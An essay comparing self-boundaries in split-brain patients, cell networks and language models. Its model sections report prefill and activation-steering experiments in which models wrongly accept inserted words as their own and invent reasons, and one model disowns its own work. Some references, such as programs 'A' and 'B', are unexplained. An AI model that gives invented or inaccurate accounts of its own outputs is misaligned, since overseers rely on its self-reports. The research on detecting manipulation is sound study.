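Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere mostly receives visual input from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. *Visual integration across fixation* describes a typical effect, in which a patient shown a picture on the left reports seeing nothing but can draw the object with the left hand.

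In 1967, Michael Gazzaniga described a case in which an experimenter flashed a red or green light to a patient's right hemisphere and asked what colour it was. The left hemisphere controlled speech but had not received the light, so the patient's first answer was a guess. When the experimenter allowed a second try, the patient usually got it right. Gazzaniga proposed that the right hemisphere had seen red, heard the voice say "green", and produced a frown and a shake of the head. The left hemisphere then registered the movement and changed the answer.

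The patient heard the wrong guess spoken aloud and felt the head movement that corrected it, so neither signal depended on the severed fibres. A shake of the head is enough to identify the answer when there are two colours, but with ten digits it would rule out only one, and the second guess would be right one time in nine. An experimenter who suspects such cues can therefore test for them by offering more options. Under Attie and Lynch's rule for joining programs, the guess is also not wholly internal to the patient, since anyone else in the room can hear it.

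Cues only partly explain why these patients seem so unified. *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, lists two other explanations, and all three could be true together. Deeper connections that the surgeon leaves intact may carry information between the hemispheres, and each hemisphere may have some control over the hand on its own side.

*Visual integration across fixation* reports 2023 experiments on a patient known as DDC. He was very poor at judging whether two things on opposite sides of his gaze matched, yet he felt very confident about his answers. He could combine information from the two sides when the task made him work deliberately, step by step. The paper proposes a fast, automatic route between the hemispheres, which the operation damages, and a slow, conscious one. But we would also expect this kind of slow work if the hemispheres were cueing each other, so the pattern alone does not show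 which explanation is right. DDC's confidence matters more here because it shows that someone can treat two sets of data as one without having combined them.

### Two thinkers who both say "I"

In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient contains two thinkers, which she calls L and R after the hemispheres, but is one person. Her argument depends on how L, which does most or all of the talking, describes R's actions. L may say "I didn't mean to do that" about something R did, but never says that somebody else did it.

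Schechter explains this by the body that L and R share. People ordinarily distinguish themselves from others because each person feels and directly moves one body, and perceives all other bodies from outside. L and R feel and move the same body, so they can distinguish the patient from other people this way, but not themselves from each other. Schechter thinks that persons must be able to recognise one another as distinct thinkers who can judge each other. R cannot be embarrassed in front of L, any more than someone can be embarrassed in front of their own left hand. L and R therefore relate to each other as parts of one person.

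Schechter responds to the objection that L would notice another thinker in the same body by asking how far out of control a person's behaviour would have to feel before they drew that conclusion. People with an addiction may give up a drug and take it again several times in a day, yet they ask what is wrong with them rather than whether someone else shares their body. Split-brain patients had also lived for years with seizures they could not stop, and they know they have had brain surgery, which gives them another explanation for anything strange.

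This explains well why L would not notice R, but it also makes L's failure to notice poor evidence about how many thinkers there are. If Schechter is right, L's use of "I" correctly marks the whole patient's actions as those of one person, but it also attributes to L many things that L did not do. The shake of the head passes between two thinkers within one person, and L's "I" is accurate only about the person. Dror and Harnad's imagined twins, who share every body part, would face the same difficulty, but since they are supposed to talk to each other, they must have some other way of telling whose remark is whose.

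### Signals without a sender

The biologist Michael Levin describes cells that have even less information for telling their own data from data they receive. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) defines a self by the limits, in space and time, of the events it can measure, model and try to affect. On this view, a self can grow when cells join together. Many cells are connected by gap junctions, small channels that lead directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next.

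Most signals between cells arrive at receptors on the surface, so the cell's machinery treats them as coming from outside. A signal through a gap junction bypasses these receptors. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* gives the example of calcium, which rises suddenly after an injury. Calcium has "no metadata on it to describe whose signal it is", so once it spreads, a cell cannot tell a record of its own injury from one of its neighbour's. *Bioelectric networks* calls this an "owner wiping property" and says that it partly erases the cells' individual identities. Gap junctions also open and close in response to voltage, so the group of connected cells can change. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin's 2022 paper, uses gap junctions to explain how the borders of a self can shrink as well as grow.

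We can state the condition exactly. Let O be the origin of a signal, either the cell itself or a neighbour, and let m be the state the signal produces inside the cell. The mark is missing completely if

P(O = own | m) = P(O = own)

for every m, which means that the signal's effect gives no information about its origin. If signals weakened as they spread, a strong one would more probably be the cell's own, and the mark would only be faint. Levin's account therefore allows degrees, as "partly" suggests.

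Levin reports that when experimenters disturb the early steps that give an embryo its left and right sides, each whole region still becomes either left or right, at random, instead of its cells taking sides independently. This is good evidence that the cells coordinate, and a reason to study the region as a unit, but it is weaker evidence that missing marks are what make the cells one self. Cells could also coordinate by exchanging clearly marked signals, as the pilots in a cockpit do. And two households that draw water from one tank remain separate even though they cannot tell whose water is whose. Missing marks remove one way of separating the cells, but Levin's definition also requires that the joined cells pursue larger goals together.

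### Words placed in a model's reply

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, and each piece goes back in as input for the next. A programmer can also insert words the model never produced, which is called prefilling. Both kinds of words then arrive in the same stream, with nothing in the text itself to distinguish them.

Lindsey (2026) tested whether models could tell their own replies from text inserted in their place, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey gave a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but replaced the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident, and models usually said it was an accident.

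Lindsey then changed the model's activations before the inserted word. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Lindsey found a pattern for "bread" by recording the activations when a model was about to talk about bread and subtracting the average for 100 other words. When Lindsey added this pattern while the model was processing the sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 more often replied that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason. Adding the pattern for another word did not have this effect, and neither did adding the "bread" pattern later, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant the word.

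So whether the model accepted the word as its own depended partly on whether the word fitted what the model had computed earlier. That earlier computation resembles the copy of a motor command, and Lindsey's added pattern caused an error in the comparison much as a rubber hand does. The experimenter supplied both the word and the pattern, so the model was wrong to accept the word as its own.

The effect was real but fragile. Lindsey tested 50 sentence-word pairs with a single form of the question. Adding the pattern worked only within a certain range of the model's layers (the successive stages of its processing) and worked best slightly past the middle. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect at their best settings, and many other models showed a smaller one. Lindsey calls such abilities highly unreliable. The paper's figure of about 20% comes from a different test, in which Opus 4 and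 4.1 had to notice an added pattern and name it.

That other test has had mixed results since. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated it in large open models and found that the models could detect that something was wrong without reliably identifying what. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model reported earlier additions 39.9% of the time, with false alarms in 0.8% of cases, after reading a document that explained how it might be able to do so. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed replication.

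### Two marks in one model

Follow-up work on inserted words suggests that one model can mark the same text in two ways. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, first looked at how confidently models predict the next word. They measured this by entropy,

H = −Σ p_v log p_v,

where p_v is the probability that the model gives to v as the next piece of text. H is near zero when the model is almost certain. Five models read answers that each of them had written to the same 20 prompts, and every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Nobody had asked the models who wrote what. Their predictions differed anyway.

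G. and Lindsey then asked Llama 3.1 70B whether its answer had been prefilled. They gave it an open request, such as to think of a food, and started its answer for it, in this case with "Haggis is". Across five topics, the model gave a probability of between 56% and 99% that its answer had been prefilled. They next replaced the stored results of processing the request with those from a request that matched the prefill, such as to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1% in four topics and to 16% in the fifth. When the model had chosen its own topic, replacing the stored results with ones that did not match the topic led it to wrongly report a prefill in all eight topics they tried, though the timing mattered.

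The replacement worked even after the model had finished the answer, just before it gave its verdict. The entropy of its predictions during the answer was already fixed by then, so the experimenters could reverse the verdict without changing the entropy. They also found that the verdict did not depend on the part of the activations that tracks surprise, which affects entropy. The model apparently compares the answer with the request when someone asks, rather than storing a label with each word. According to source monitoring theory, people do roughly the same with memories.

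In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer independent or blockbuster games. They inserted text that argued against a model's usual choice and asked whether it had written the text. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly denied writing between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing its own text. Averaging its accuracy on inserted and genuine text gives at best (35 + 100)/2, or about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. With more explanation and encouragement, it caught 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

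In about a quarter of the trials for two of the three kinds of insertion, the model went back to its usual preference without reporting that anything was wrong. It behaved as if the text were foreign even though its answer accepted the text. Wang and colleagues also found that the answer depended on style, and sometimes on incidental details. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had put hidden tags into another model's messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that it had not written those messages. In long programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work as well as the work of other models, so a boundary based on its answers would exclude most of what it had done.

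### Whose mark to use

Marks help explain how a system behaves, but they don't settle where it ends. A brain that discounts self-caused touch is better at noticing when something else touches the body, and a model that recognises inserted text is harder to trick. To explain this behaviour, we have to know what the system treats as its own, which is a fact about the system that no investigator's choice can change. But the experiments show that what a system treats as its own can differ from what it produced and from what is part of it. If marks settled the boundary, none of these cases could be mistakes, and the rubber hand would belong to the body for as long as the illusion lasted.

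Marks also don't determine which system we should consult. Many companies' email software puts a warning on messages from outside the company. A message from one employee to another gets no warning, so the software marks it as internal, while the employee who receives it regards it as coming from someone else. Both are right, because the software applies a boundary the company chose when it listed its own addresses, and the employee applies one between people. Similarly, B might record that the web page came from A, while a log for all three programs recorded only what came from the web or the user, and both records would be accurate.

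Lindsey's definition of introspection also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A model's report about its own state counts as introspection only if the state influences the report internally, without passing through text the model has produced. Otherwise the model might be working out its state by reading its own words, as an outsider could. This rule is sensible for studying a model, but it places the model's words outside the system. If the system is an agent that includes its saved notes, a state that affects a later report through those notes does so inside the system.
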